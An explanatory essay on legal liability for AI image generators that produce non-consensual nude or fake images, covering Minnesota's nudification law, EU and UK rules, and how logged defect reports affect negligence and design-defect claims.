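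Minnesota's AI "nudification" law took effect on 1 August, after a judge refused to stop it. He refused again on 4 September, without deciding the free speech question. By then, xAI had changed Grok in the state, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). A federal appeals court later put the law on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*).

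The EU's ban, now in force, appears to cover systems built to undress people and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent that use. The second category matters most for general image generators. What counts as "reasonable" will be disputed, but a provider that has ignored a report of a reproducible failure will find it harder to argue that its measures were reasonable. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 has a narrower offence, for tools made or adapted to produce child abuse images. A general image generator whose filter lets some of these images through would not normally fit that description.

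### What a logged report can prove

In principle, a claim for defective design doesn't depend on what the maker knew, though claims for negligence and failure to warn usually do, and the size of a penalty can too. Popular AI gives the maximum penalty for each wilful violation as $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon.

Suppose that in March a provider closes the report about the MP's fake arrest as "by design". In June, a user types nearly the same prompt and posts a fake image of a second MP being arrested. The second MP's lawyers could ask for the March file. It would show that somebody had sent the provider the prompt and told it that nine of 20 attempts had produced fakes, and that an employee had read both.

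The South Carolina woman's removal requests to X came after Grok had made her picture, so they can't show that xAI knew of the danger beforehand, though they might help a later victim show it. Her lawyers rely on public material to show earlier knowledge. They cite a journalist who got topless videos of Taylor Swift from Grok in August 2025 without asking for nudity, and an xAI employee who had written in July that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team.

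A cautious company lawyer might conclude that receiving fewer reports is safer. The company could publish a narrow reporting scope, offer a feedback button that issues no case numbers, and keep engineers from writing anything that sounds like an admission. Some companies' behavior is consistent with this. Microsoft's legal department wanted Shane Jones to delete his public letter, and many of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied had no public reporting channel. But neither fact shows that fear of lawsuits is the cause, since Microsoft never explained its request and a company without a channel may simply not have got round to setting one up.

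Avoiding reports is also a poor defence. A company can be negligent over a fault it should have known about, and people who can't report a fault privately may publish it. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has made a plausible case. If the company fails to produce it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Once a report is on file, the company's best protection is to repair the fault. American federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair, such as a fixed filter, to prove that the earlier product was defective. There is some evidence from Minnesota that legal exposure leads companies to change their products, although xAI faced an enormous fine there rather than a file of old reports.

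Good records can help a defendant too. xAI's case against Harwood depends on showing that Grok refused him. A provider that recorded why it accepted a remaining risk can produce its test results and argue that no better design was practical. A judge may disagree, but the provider would be worse off with no record that it had considered the question.

Probably, companies that already accept defect reports have a strong reason to act on them, and other companies have a weak reason to put off accepting them. A legal duty to accept and log these reports would remove the option to delay, but Article 73 doesn't impose one on ordinary image generators.

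The researcher doesn't need to write like a lawyer, because it is up to a court to decide whether the fault is legally a defect, possibly years later and in a case brought by a stranger.
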